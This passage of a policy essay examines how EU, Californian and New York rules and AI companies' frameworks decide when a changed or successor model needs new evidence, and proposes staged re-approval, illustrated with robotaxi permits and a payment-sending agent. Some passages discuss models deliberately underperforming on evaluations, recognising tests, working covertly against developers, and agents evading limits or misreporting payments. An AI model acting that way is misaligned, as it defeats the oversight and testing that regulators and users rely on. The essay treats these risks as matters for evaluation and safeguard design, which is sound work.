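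General-purpose language models fit these arrangements badly. A change control plan works for a program that looks for misplaced feeding tubes because its purpose is clear. When a manufacturer replaces the language model inside a medical assistant, the assistant's answers may change on thousands of subjects at once. Current guidance does not authorize "unrestricted model replacement", according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. In a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA suggested that manufacturers could retest modified devices on benchmarks. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that some developers now choose updates to one AI model based on grades from another, and that the FDA has not yet said what evidence such an update would need.

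## What must developers now show when a model changes?

Unlike a medical device, a general-purpose model has no single defined purpose, and its developer may change it every few weeks. Lawmakers who want some control over those changes have to decide which ones require a new assessment, what the developer must then show, and who checks it. The European Union, California and New York have each written rules on this, and the largest AI companies have their own policies.

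### High-risk systems in Europe

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its heaviest duties for high-risk systems. These are either parts of regulated products, such as medical devices, or systems with a use that the Act lists as sensitive, such as ranking job applicants. The provider, usually the company that puts the system on the market, must first carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements for accuracy, training data, human oversight and similar matters. The Act treats a substantially modified system as new, so the provider must assess it again.

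According to Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a change counts as substantial only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose that the assessment covered. The provider of a system that keeps learning can therefore describe changes in advance and make them without a new assessment, much as an American manufacturer can under a predetermined change control plan. Even when a new assessment is needed, the company needn't repeat tests of anything the modification left unchanged, under the European Commission's general guide to product rules.

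Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then starts using it to pick existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. These changes are probably a substantial modification, which makes the retailer the new provider and requires it to assess the result. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, specifies that the original vendor must then give the retailer technical documents, explain the system's known limitations and ways of failing, and provide access for testing.

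It is harder to say whether a vendor needs a new assessment when it replaces the language model inside the hiring software with a newer one. According to Schnurr, this may depend on whether the original assessment anticipated the swap. A vendor who wrote a broad assessment might therefore avoid a new one that a vendor who wrote a narrow assessment would have to do. Yet Yu and colleagues found that a newer model can be worse at the same job, so the swap could be just as harmful in both cases.

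A planned update to one system can also disrupt other, unchanged systems. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital program rates patients' risk before surgery, and a second program uses the rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first program's maker retrains it on data from newer patients, following a plan declared in advance, and the program becomes more accurate. But its ratings now mean something slightly different, so the alarm program may miss patients it would have caught before. Together the two programs have become more dangerous, but neither has clearly undergone a substantial modification.

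Small updates could also add up, like the three tumour-detection programs that each lost a little accuracy. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, could require periodic checks on whether a series of minor changes has become substantial. He also wants routine updates to stay outside the rules, because companies might otherwise avoid improving their products. That argument suits Apple, Microsoft and the other technology companies that gave support or input to the series in which his paper appeared, but Ladkin's story of the temperature sensor illustrates the same problem with strict rules.

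In most of the listed uses, including hiring, the provider assesses the system itself. Outside bodies assess some other systems, mainly where product law already requires it, as it does for many medical devices. National authorities can investigate later, but if one company makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, the amended Act usually leaves investigation to the AI Office alone. A company that decides its update isn't substantial may therefore have to defend that decision only if an authority asks.

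These duties don't apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendments delaying them came into force on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline of 2 August. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. Cars fall almost entirely outside these rules because they have their own approval system, which Tesla used in the Netherlands.

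Systems already on sale get further relief. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that if a company lawfully sells at least one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without new obligations as long as the design stays the same. A hiring program launched in November 2027 could stay on the market for years without a conformity assessment, but a version with a significantly better design would need one. This rewards companies for leaving old systems unchanged, even if they know how to improve them.

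### General-purpose models that someone modifies

The high-risk rules work by comparing a changed system with the one that passed the original assessment. A general-purpose assistant may never have had such an assessment. Schnurr imagines a company that gives a chatbot to all its staff, including the personnel department, which starts using it to summarise CVs and compare candidates. At some point the chatbot may have become a high-risk hiring system, but it is unclear when. If its developer then adds planning and access to other software, it might start doing high-risk work without anyone deciding that it should.

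The AI Act also places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. In July 2025, the Commission published guidelines on when a business that modifies someone else's model takes on those duties. According to Schnurr's summary, it does so if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks.

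The guidelines' rough test was whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original model. Most businesses that adapt a large model to their own documents use a tiny fraction of that, so they avoid a lot of paperwork. But computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. A small amount of extra training can make a model stop refusing dangerous requests, and connecting a model to a bank account requires no training.

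It is also unclear when a trial counts as a release. Before launching a new version, developers often use it to answer some users' questions or give it to selected customers. The Act exempts research and development before a launch, but not testing in real-world conditions. For high-risk systems, it allows such tests under rules that include a written plan and participants' consent, but Schnurr finds no equivalent for general-purpose models. A strict reading could impose full duties on every small trial, while a lenient one could let a company expose thousands of people to an unassessed model by classing the trial as research.

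### When one model's evidence may stand for another's

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed answer to whether an assessment can carry over. It sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their duties on systemic risk. Following the code is voluntary. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

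Under the code, a company can skip some checks if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The comparison covers one risk at a time, so the company might be able to skip checks for biological weapons risks but not for cyberattack risks.

The company must first have a suitable reference model. It must know that model's design, abilities and safeguards well, and under the code a company that built the model counts as knowing it well enough. The reference model must also have passed a full risk assessment that the company reported to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025. The company must also have no good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

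The new model must then be close enough to the reference model. It qualifies only if the company foresees no materially different way it could cause the harm, and knows of no difference in design, behaviour, tools or safeguards that would foreseeably make the risk materially greater. The new model must also not score higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard small gains in ability that don't materially raise the risk.

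If the new model qualifies, the company doesn't have to hire independent evaluators for that risk or give outside researchers free access to study it after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company also doesn't have to write six-monthly reports or publish a summary of its assessment. The company still has to send the AI Office a report that justifies the comparison.

These conditions resemble the no-worse claims that Littlewood and colleagues studied, but the company doesn't have to state how confident it is. This omission matters because benchmark scores are noisy. If two models are both right 70% of the time and each answers 200 different questions, their scores can differ by 9 percentage points by chance. Reducing that margin to 1 point would take about 16,000 questions for each model, or fewer if both answered the same ones. Samwald and colleagues tell companies to leave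 a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors, but don't give a number.

The benchmark condition also rests on the assumption that a less capable model is safer. This is reasonable for biological weapons, where the main worry is how much the model can help, but less so for deception or loss of control, because a model can become less honest without becoming more capable. The condition about known differences might cover such a change, but only if the company has looked for it. Before releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, OpenAI could truthfully have said that it knew of no such difference.

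Another problem is that a model could underperform on purpose, since models qualify for the exemption by scoring low. The code partly deals with this by requiring evaluation methods that minimise the risk of deception. If a model can hide its abilities from those methods too, it could seem similar to a much weaker reference model.

The code is better designed than American device clearance in that an exempted model apparently can't become the reference for the next one, because its developer hasn't completed the full assessment. That should prevent long chains of comparisons like those behind the surgical meshes. But the oldest models can still serve as references merely because they were already on sale.

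If a reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another or complete the checks it skipped. By then, it may have replaced both models.

### Which changes reopen an assessment

Samwald and colleagues also list changes that can undermine an earlier assessment, including further training, access to additional tools, more computing power while the model runs, and new uses. If a deliberate change materially undermines the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, the company must complete a full assessment and update its report before releasing the change. It can keep any parts of the previous assessment that still apply.

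A developer may also have to reopen its assessment after an incident, even one involving another company's similar model. For example, if a rival's model helped with a serious cyberattack, the developer might have to reassess its own model.

The code suggests that at least 20 working days of testing is appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. A company that releases a new version every month would therefore be testing almost continuously, and would have a strong incentive to argue that each version is similar to the last.

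The AI Office normally receives the company's report by launch day, but the company doesn't need the Office's approval to launch. The company can deliver the full report up to 15 working days later if it sends a shorter one first and the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. Under the code, the regulator gets much more information than the public, but the developer still judges whether its own evidence is good enough.

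### California, New York and Washington

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the National Law Review, it covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which the law calls a "frontier model", and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one.

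The basic report includes the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. A developer can truthfully report that no outsider took part, and the section sets no score or risk level that would stop a release.

Under the law, large developers decide for themselves when a model has changed enough to require a new report, and explain in a published framework how they decide. One company could count any new tool as a substantial modification, while another could count only a new round of training. A company that chose a very high threshold could make many updates without publishing a new report.

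California does, however, require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a company promises to retest a model before giving it new tools, skipping the test is illegal. The company can weaken the promise, but must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. This gives journalists and researchers something to check, although it doesn't guarantee that the original promise was good.

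New York's RAISE Act will have almost the same rule from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that aligned it closely with the Californian law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York also lets developers define in their frameworks which modifications count as substantial, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

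New York's version requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains. The law also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department might be able to use that power to limit companies' freedom to define a substantial modification.

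The federal government has put pressure on these state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that an executive order President Trump signed on 11 December 2025 told agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider obstacles to a "minimally burdensome national standard". That instruction doesn't specify what developers must show when a model changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that California may let developers comply with a federal standard instead of SB 53 if that standard is similar or stricter.

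The federal government has intervened in particular releases, as with its export controls on Fable 5, but that intervention produced no published standard for developers to meet.

### What the companies promise

State law relies on companies' own frameworks, so the triggers in those frameworks matter a great deal. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared Anthropic's May 2025 policy with OpenAI's from April and Google DeepMind's from September. Companies revise these documents often, so the 2025 versions show the general approach but may differ from the current rules.

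All three policies use capability thresholds. A model that reaches a certain level of ability in an area such as hacking or biology needs stronger safeguards. The policies differ in how they decide when to test again.

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model needed a full assessment if it was notably more capable than the last fully assessed model. This meant either a fourfold increase in effective computing power, which also counts better training methods, or six months of accumulated improvements. A model below both limits could rely on the earlier assessment.

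Comparing each model with the last one fully assessed prevents small updates from adding up to a large change without a full assessment. Suppose every update is equivalent to 1.5 times as much computing power. If Anthropic compared each version only with the one before, no update would reach the fourfold limit. Compared with the last fully assessed model, the third update reaches 3.4 times and the fourth reaches 5.1, so the fourth needs a full assessment.

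OpenAI's 2025 policy relied more on judgement. It covered new models, and significant new features or other changes that meant the company's existing reports on a model's abilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applied. Google DeepMind's first policy, from 2024, aimed to test models on a fixed schedule, after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training. Outsiders can check a schedule more easily, but a new tool can make a model more dangerous between scheduled tests.

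When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, it assessed the new versions but reused its earlier safeguards. This is sensible if the new versions have similar abilities to the old ones, because the company checks what may have changed and keeps safeguards designed for that level of risk.

A month later, on 1 September, OpenAI told reporters that its forthcoming model, Astra, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026) reports that Astra was the first OpenAI model to trigger the company's tougher safeguards. OpenAI made it harder to get Astra's help with harmful hacking and planned to monitor the model for signs that it had broken through its safeguards. The company warned that these measures might sometimes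 slow or stop legitimate work.

This is good evidence that a threshold can lead a company to accept some disadvantage. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran its own tests and decided which safeguards were sufficient. Thresholds based on ability can also miss faults like those of GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model could have those faults without becoming any better at hacking.

### Two changes, several rules

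The table shows how each rule would probably treat two hypothetical changes to a popular assistant. In the first, the developer replaces the model with one that costs half as much to run and does equally well on tests of ability. In the second, the developer keeps the model but lets it read users' email and make payments.

| Rule | Cheaper model of equal ability | Same model with new tools |
|---|---|---|
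| EU high-risk rules, from December 2027 | In hiring software, a new assessment if the swap is unplanned and affects compliance | The same test in hiring software, but often no assessment for a general assistant |
| Commission guidelines on modified models | Apply only if another company made the cheaper version by significantly changing the model | Probably no new duties |
| EU code of practice | A new report, perhaps without outside testing | A full assessment before release, if the tools materially undermine the old one |
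| California now, New York from January 2027 | A public report if the new model is large enough | A public report if the company's own definition covers tools |
| Anthropic's 2025 policy | Probably no full assessment | No full assessment unless measured ability rises enough or six months of improvements build up |
| OpenAI's 2025 policy | Existing reports may still apply | New reports if the old ones no longer apply |

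The cheaper model could escape some rules if it took less computation to train. In California, a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations might not count as a frontier model, however capable it is. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but a smaller model can still be classified that way if it matches the abilities of the most advanced ones.

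A model can make new mistakes even when its score stays the same or improves, as in Bansal and colleagues' example of the doctor. The EU's high-risk rules might catch this in a listed use, since a change that affects accuracy can require a new assessment. The other rules mainly address catastrophic risks or gains in ability, so they probably wouldn't cover bad tax advice.

New tools make a model's mistakes more harmful. Of these public rules, only the code of practice lists additional tools as a possible reason to reassess a model, and the developer still decides whether their effect is material. A payment error that costs a household its rent is unlikely to count as a systemic risk.

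A large developer that follows the code could close part of the gap in California with little extra work by adopting the code's list of changes, including new tools, as its own definition of a substantial modification. It would already have done most of the assessment for the AI Office, and California accepts the required information as part of a larger document. The public would then learn about changes that the developer might otherwise report only to the AI Office.

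## How could trust be re-earned at each capability step?

Current rules mostly let developers decide which changes need new evidence, and rarely specify how good that evidence has to be. A stricter approach would make each successor earn its permissions again in seven stages. Regulators, engineers and doctors already use most of these stages, but seldom all together.

| Stage | Where the idea comes from |
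|---|---|
| 1. Define the step | The operating limits written into California's permits for driverless cars |
| 2. Decide which old evidence still applies | Littlewood's and Salako's work on no-worse claims |
| 3. Test what is new | The FDA's separate review of new functions in medical devices |
| 4. Run the successor beside the old version without letting it act | Silent trials of medical AI, in which doctors don't see the program's predictions |
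| 5. Release it under limits, with pass and fail criteria fixed beforehand | Change control plans for medical devices |
| 6. Lift one restriction at a time | Waymo's expansion by area and road type |
| 7. Let the approval lapse at the next step | The "proven in use" conditions for industrial software |

California's permits come closest to the full procedure, and they have existed long enough for one company to lose them and another to expand under them.

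### California's permits for driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three kinds of permit for self-driving cars. The first allows a company to test its cars with a trained driver at the wheel, the second to test them with nobody at the wheel, and the third to offer them to the public. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. Permits to operate without a driver come with limits on conditions such as area, road type and weather, and the company needs approval before it goes beyond them.

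The first companies qualified under rules that set no maximum crash rate. Companies certified that their cars could handle the conditions they had applied for, and reported their crashes. During testing, they also reported how often the software or the driver ended automatic driving. Officials then had to judge whether the results were good enough.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, reached the last stage. It began charging for driverless rides in June 2022, at first only at night and in part of San Francisco. The city's fire department objected that driverless cars were getting in the way of its crews, but on 10 August 2023 the commission let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge for rides throughout the city at all hours, which lifted two of Cruise's restrictions at once. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet.

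On 2 October a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over after a crash is normally sensible, but the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact.

Cruise's cars had by then driven about 5 million miles without a driver. Even if nothing like this had happened in those miles, the company could have been 95% confident only that it would happen less than once every 1.7 million miles. A fleet of 400 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, covers that distance in about six weeks.

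On 24 October the DMV suspended both permits that let Cruise operate without a driver. It said that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. An inquiry commissioned by Cruise later found that staff had tried to show officials the full video over a poor connection but had not told them about the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis that December.

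The DMV let Cruise keep its permit to test with a driver. A staged system allows this kind of response because a regulator can send a company back to an earlier stage without shutting it down. But officials learned late about the most serious part of the crash because they had relied on the company to tell them, and extra stages would not have fixed that.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has expanded more gradually. It offered driverless rides in the suburbs of Phoenix before San Francisco, and in 2024 it won permission to charge for them in Los Angeles. It began driverless freeway rides in Phoenix in January 2024 for its own employees only, and opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025.

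By the end of September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver. The company reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads in the same cities, and about 80% fewer with any injury. This is a much fairer comparison than Tesla's because it accounts for where the cars drive. But the distance is less than half of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's method requires for conclusions about deaths. The data is also weak evidence about motorways, where public rides had not yet begun.

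Federal regulators have found faults that Waymo's staged expansion did not prevent. NHTSA investigated collisions with objects such as gates and chains, closing the case in July 2025 after two recalls. That October it opened another investigation because a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported about 20 similar cases, some of them after Waymo updated its software to fix the problem, and Waymo issued a recall in December. In January 2026 NHTSA opened a third investigation after a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

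A company that expands by area and road type can easily miss a danger like this. The permit doesn't distinguish between a street outside a school at midnight and the same street at eight in the morning, when driving there is harder. The definition of a step has to include whatever makes the task harder, even if it can't be shown on a map.

### Measuring a step

Motorway driving is easy to recognise as a new capability, but a new language model may improve at thousands of tasks at once. Some developers therefore want to measure the size of the step with a single number.

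In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th piece of a text with N pieces, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gave every correct piece of text a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, and developers often use its logarithm, called the loss. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. If so, perplexity measures the source of a model's abilities more directly than any one exam does.

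In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't specify where that limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

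Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results, so it doesn't reflect what the model learns in that stage. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also warned that a limit would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and would give them time to find better ways to train models.

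Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Perplexity also depends on the test text and on how a model's software splits it into pieces, which makes different companies' models hard to compare.

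A limit on perplexity might still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that when perplexity stays the same, the scores of models with downloadable weights on a general index of capability rise 52% as fast as those of the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the same would hold, especially since a limit would give companies a reason to put more effort into everything it didn't cover.

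Exams have a different weakness, which is that they can become too easy to show what a model can't do. Companies justify releases partly by showing that a model is not capable enough to cause certain harms, but *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that few tests are now hard enough to show this. Once a model answers every question correctly, its score gives only a minimum for its ability. The post suggests testing models on problems that nobody has solved yet.

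None of these numbers changes when a company gives an existing model more authority. An assistant that gains access to a bank account has the same perplexity as before. A sensible definition of a step would therefore include a model's permissions, tools, users and operating limits as well as its measured ability, and a change in any of these would count as a new step. A large fall in perplexity should trigger a new assessment, but an unchanged value shouldn't exempt a model from one.

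A company can try to avoid review by labelling its changes minor. Additions to a list of permissions are hard to disguise, but a retrained model can look like routine maintenance. It would help to compare every version with the last one that passed a full review, as under Anthropic's 2025 policy, and to have an outside body pick some "minor" changes at random for full review. If it picked one in ten, a company that mislabelled ten changes would have about a 65% chance of having at least one of them reviewed.

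### An office agent that starts to send payments

Suppose a company's accounts office uses an AI agent to draft payments. The agent reads each invoice and fills in the recipient and the amount, and a clerk checks the draft and sends it. In a year, the agent drafted 20,000 payments. The clerk corrected 60, and 2 wrong payments went out. The developer now offers a successor that sends payments itself, and the office decides to accept at most 1 wrong payment in 1,000.

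The old record of 1 wrong payment in 10,000 is within the limit, but it reflects the clerk's work as well as the agent's. The agent alone made 62 errors, or about 1 in 320, which is three times the limit. If the office had let the old agent send its own drafts, it could have expected about 62 wrong payments a year instead of 2.

| Old result | Does it count for the successor? |
|---|---|
| 2 wrong payments in 20,000 | No, because the clerk had removed most of the errors |
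| 60 corrections by the clerk | Yes, as an estimate of how often the old agent was wrong and as a set of difficult test cases |
| 19,938 correct drafts | Partly. The office can rerun them to see whether the successor still gets them right |
| No payments sent without permission | No, because the old agent couldn't send any |
| The developer's earlier test results predicted the error rate well | Yes for reading invoices, but not for sending money |

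The table is accurate only if the clerk noticed every error except the two. If other wrong payments went out and no supplier complained, the old agent was worse than it appears in the table. An office that wants to rely on the clerk's corrections should therefore have a second person recheck a random sample of old payments.

A successor can also inherit faults that never mattered before. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno with a system that rewrote its own instructions. Some of its tasks involved websites with untrusted security certificates, and the system responded by adding a permanent instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. An office agent might have saved a note that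 a certain supplier often changes its bank details and that this is fine. The note did little harm while a clerk checked every payment, but someone should read or delete such notes before the successor starts sending money.

### How many trials?

Under the 3/n bound, the successor must process about 3,000 payments without an error before the office can be 95% confident that it meets the limit of 1 error in 1,000 payments. The office handles about 385 payments a week, so it could collect that many in eight weeks.

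A rule that allows no errors will often reject a good system. An agent that makes 1 error in 3,000 payments is three times better than the limit requires, but has only a 37% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without one. Even an agent that makes 1 error in 10,000 would fail about a quarter of the time. The office could instead run about 4,750 trials and allow one error. This would give it the same confidence, and the agent that makes 1 error in 10,000 would pass 92% of the time. The extra trials would take another four or five weeks.

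The office has to choose one of these rules before it sees any results. Suppose an agent makes 1 error in 1,000, the most the office will accept. It has a 5% chance of passing the stricter test on any one attempt. If the developer makes a trivial adjustment after each failure and tries again, the agent has a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts. The office should therefore count failed attempts and require a longer test after each one, unless the developer can show that it has fixed the cause.

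*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, explains that the capability thresholds in AI companies' own policies are also criteria set in advance. These thresholds make it harder to reinterpret an alarming result once the model is ready to sell, but they mostly leave out ordinary failures such as misdirected payments.

The 3,000 trials also have to include enough of the cases that matter. If 5% of payments go to new suppliers, the trials include only 150 of them, and handling all 150 correctly supports only an upper limit of 1 error in 50 for such payments. Fraud is rarer still, and fraudsters will change their methods once they learn that software is sending the money. The developer should test these cases separately. It could forge invoices, hide instructions in them, cut the bank connection halfway through a payment to see whether the agent pays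 twice, and tell the agent to stop while it is working.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar method of testing for dangerous abilities, in which people simulate long parts of an attack from beginning to end. Such tests can reveal a weakness that thousands of ordinary invoices would miss. They don't show how often that weakness will matter, because nobody knows how many forged invoices the office will receive.

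Models that recognise tests could undermine both kinds of trial. The office can reduce this risk by mixing prepared cases into the agent's normal work, so they arrive through the same inbox in the same format as everything else.

### Running the successor beside the old version

For eight weeks, the old agent continues to draft payments and the clerk sends them. The successor receives the same real invoices and decides what it would pay, but the office's software blocks its payments before they reach the bank, so no money is at risk. At the end of each day, someone compares the two sets of decisions.

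Tesla has described running driving software this way, calling it "shadow mode". The software decides what it would do while a person drives, and engineers study the cases where the two differ. But a difference doesn't show whether the software or the driver was right. When the successor disagrees with the clerk, someone else may have to investigate, and if both make the same mistake, nobody will notice.

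A trial like this also leaves out the results of the successor's own actions. When a car in shadow mode decides to turn left, it never sees how the oncoming driver would react. The office agent never has a transfer rejected or gets a call from an angry supplier. If the blocked payments produce no reply, the agent may also work out that its actions have no effect. The office can send it simulated confirmations, but these will be least realistic in the unusual cases where the agent's behaviour matters most.

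For these reasons, a good result should earn the successor only a small amount of real authority.

### A release that can fail

At first, the successor might send payments of up to €500, only to suppliers the office has paid before, and only after a 24-hour delay in which the clerk can cancel them. Each cancellation should count as an error by the agent, because otherwise this stage would produce the same misleading record as the last one.

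The office writes down in advance what would stop the release. It withdraws the agent's authority at once if the agent pays anyone outside its limits, gets around the delay or gives a false account of what it has sent. One such event is enough, because the trials were supposed to show that such events don't happen. Ordinary errors need a numerical rule. Suppose the office pauses the release after three errors in the first 1,000 payments. An agent that makes 1 error in 200 would trigger the rule 88% of the time, an agent exactly at the error limit 8% of the time, and one that makes 1 error in 10,000 almost never.

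If the agent passes, the office lifts one restriction. It might raise the limit on amounts first, then allow new suppliers and finally remove the delay. If it lifted all three together and errors increased, it wouldn't know which change was responsible. Lifting them separately can still miss risks that come from combining them. A large payment to a new supplier is more dangerous than a large payment to a known supplier or a small payment to a new one, and it is what criminals who send false invoices want. The office should treat large payments to new suppliers as a further step, with its own tests.

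At eight weeks for each of the three restrictions, the agent would need almost six months to gain full authority. A small firm that makes 20 payments a month would need more than 12 years to collect 3,000 trials. The agent's developer could reach that number in six weeks by pooling results from 100 such firms, although the pooled results would be less informative for a firm with unusual suppliers. Firms could also accept a looser limit for payments they can easily recover. The full procedure is justified only where mistakes are expensive or hard to undo, which rules out uses such as suggesting meeting times.

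### Who checks the results?

The office can look at its own payments, but it can't see how the developer trained the agent or what went wrong in earlier tests. In 2026, AI companies began letting some outsiders examine this kind of evidence.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started to give a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic provided the six people with equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require it to remove certain sensitive information.

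That power mattered in November, when METR published its first assessment under the arrangement, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to describe which important evidence was missing, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

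OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. In September, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms for all four.

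| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | The first phase covers only that run |
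| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar faults | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce has access for six weeks. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce takes no payment and needed OpenAI's approval for the staff it sent. It will also give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says in its announcement that its staff do not have employee-like access.

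In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Employees often know about problems that nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

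Transluce's limit matters particularly for successors, because OpenAI uses a successor only internally before releasing it. The public can therefore read Transluce's findings about released models, but not about the model that will replace them. The board's committee will see both sets of findings and could use them to delay a release, if it is willing to.

Assessors may also soften their reports to keep their access. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it depends on good relationships with companies, and that this affected its earlier work. It let companies drop out silently, contested relatively few redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly supported nor very relevant. It still stands by its conclusions. A regulator with a legal right of access would have less reason to make such compromises, although RDW's dealings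 with Tesla suggest that regulators can also become too close to companies.

External evaluators also need to start testing early. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version, shortly before release, could not have caught some recent incidents, because they happened during development. A company's own staff are usually the first to use a more capable model, sometimes with access to valuable systems. For AI developers, limited release therefore begins with internal use, and the tests should come before that.

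### When the approval lapses

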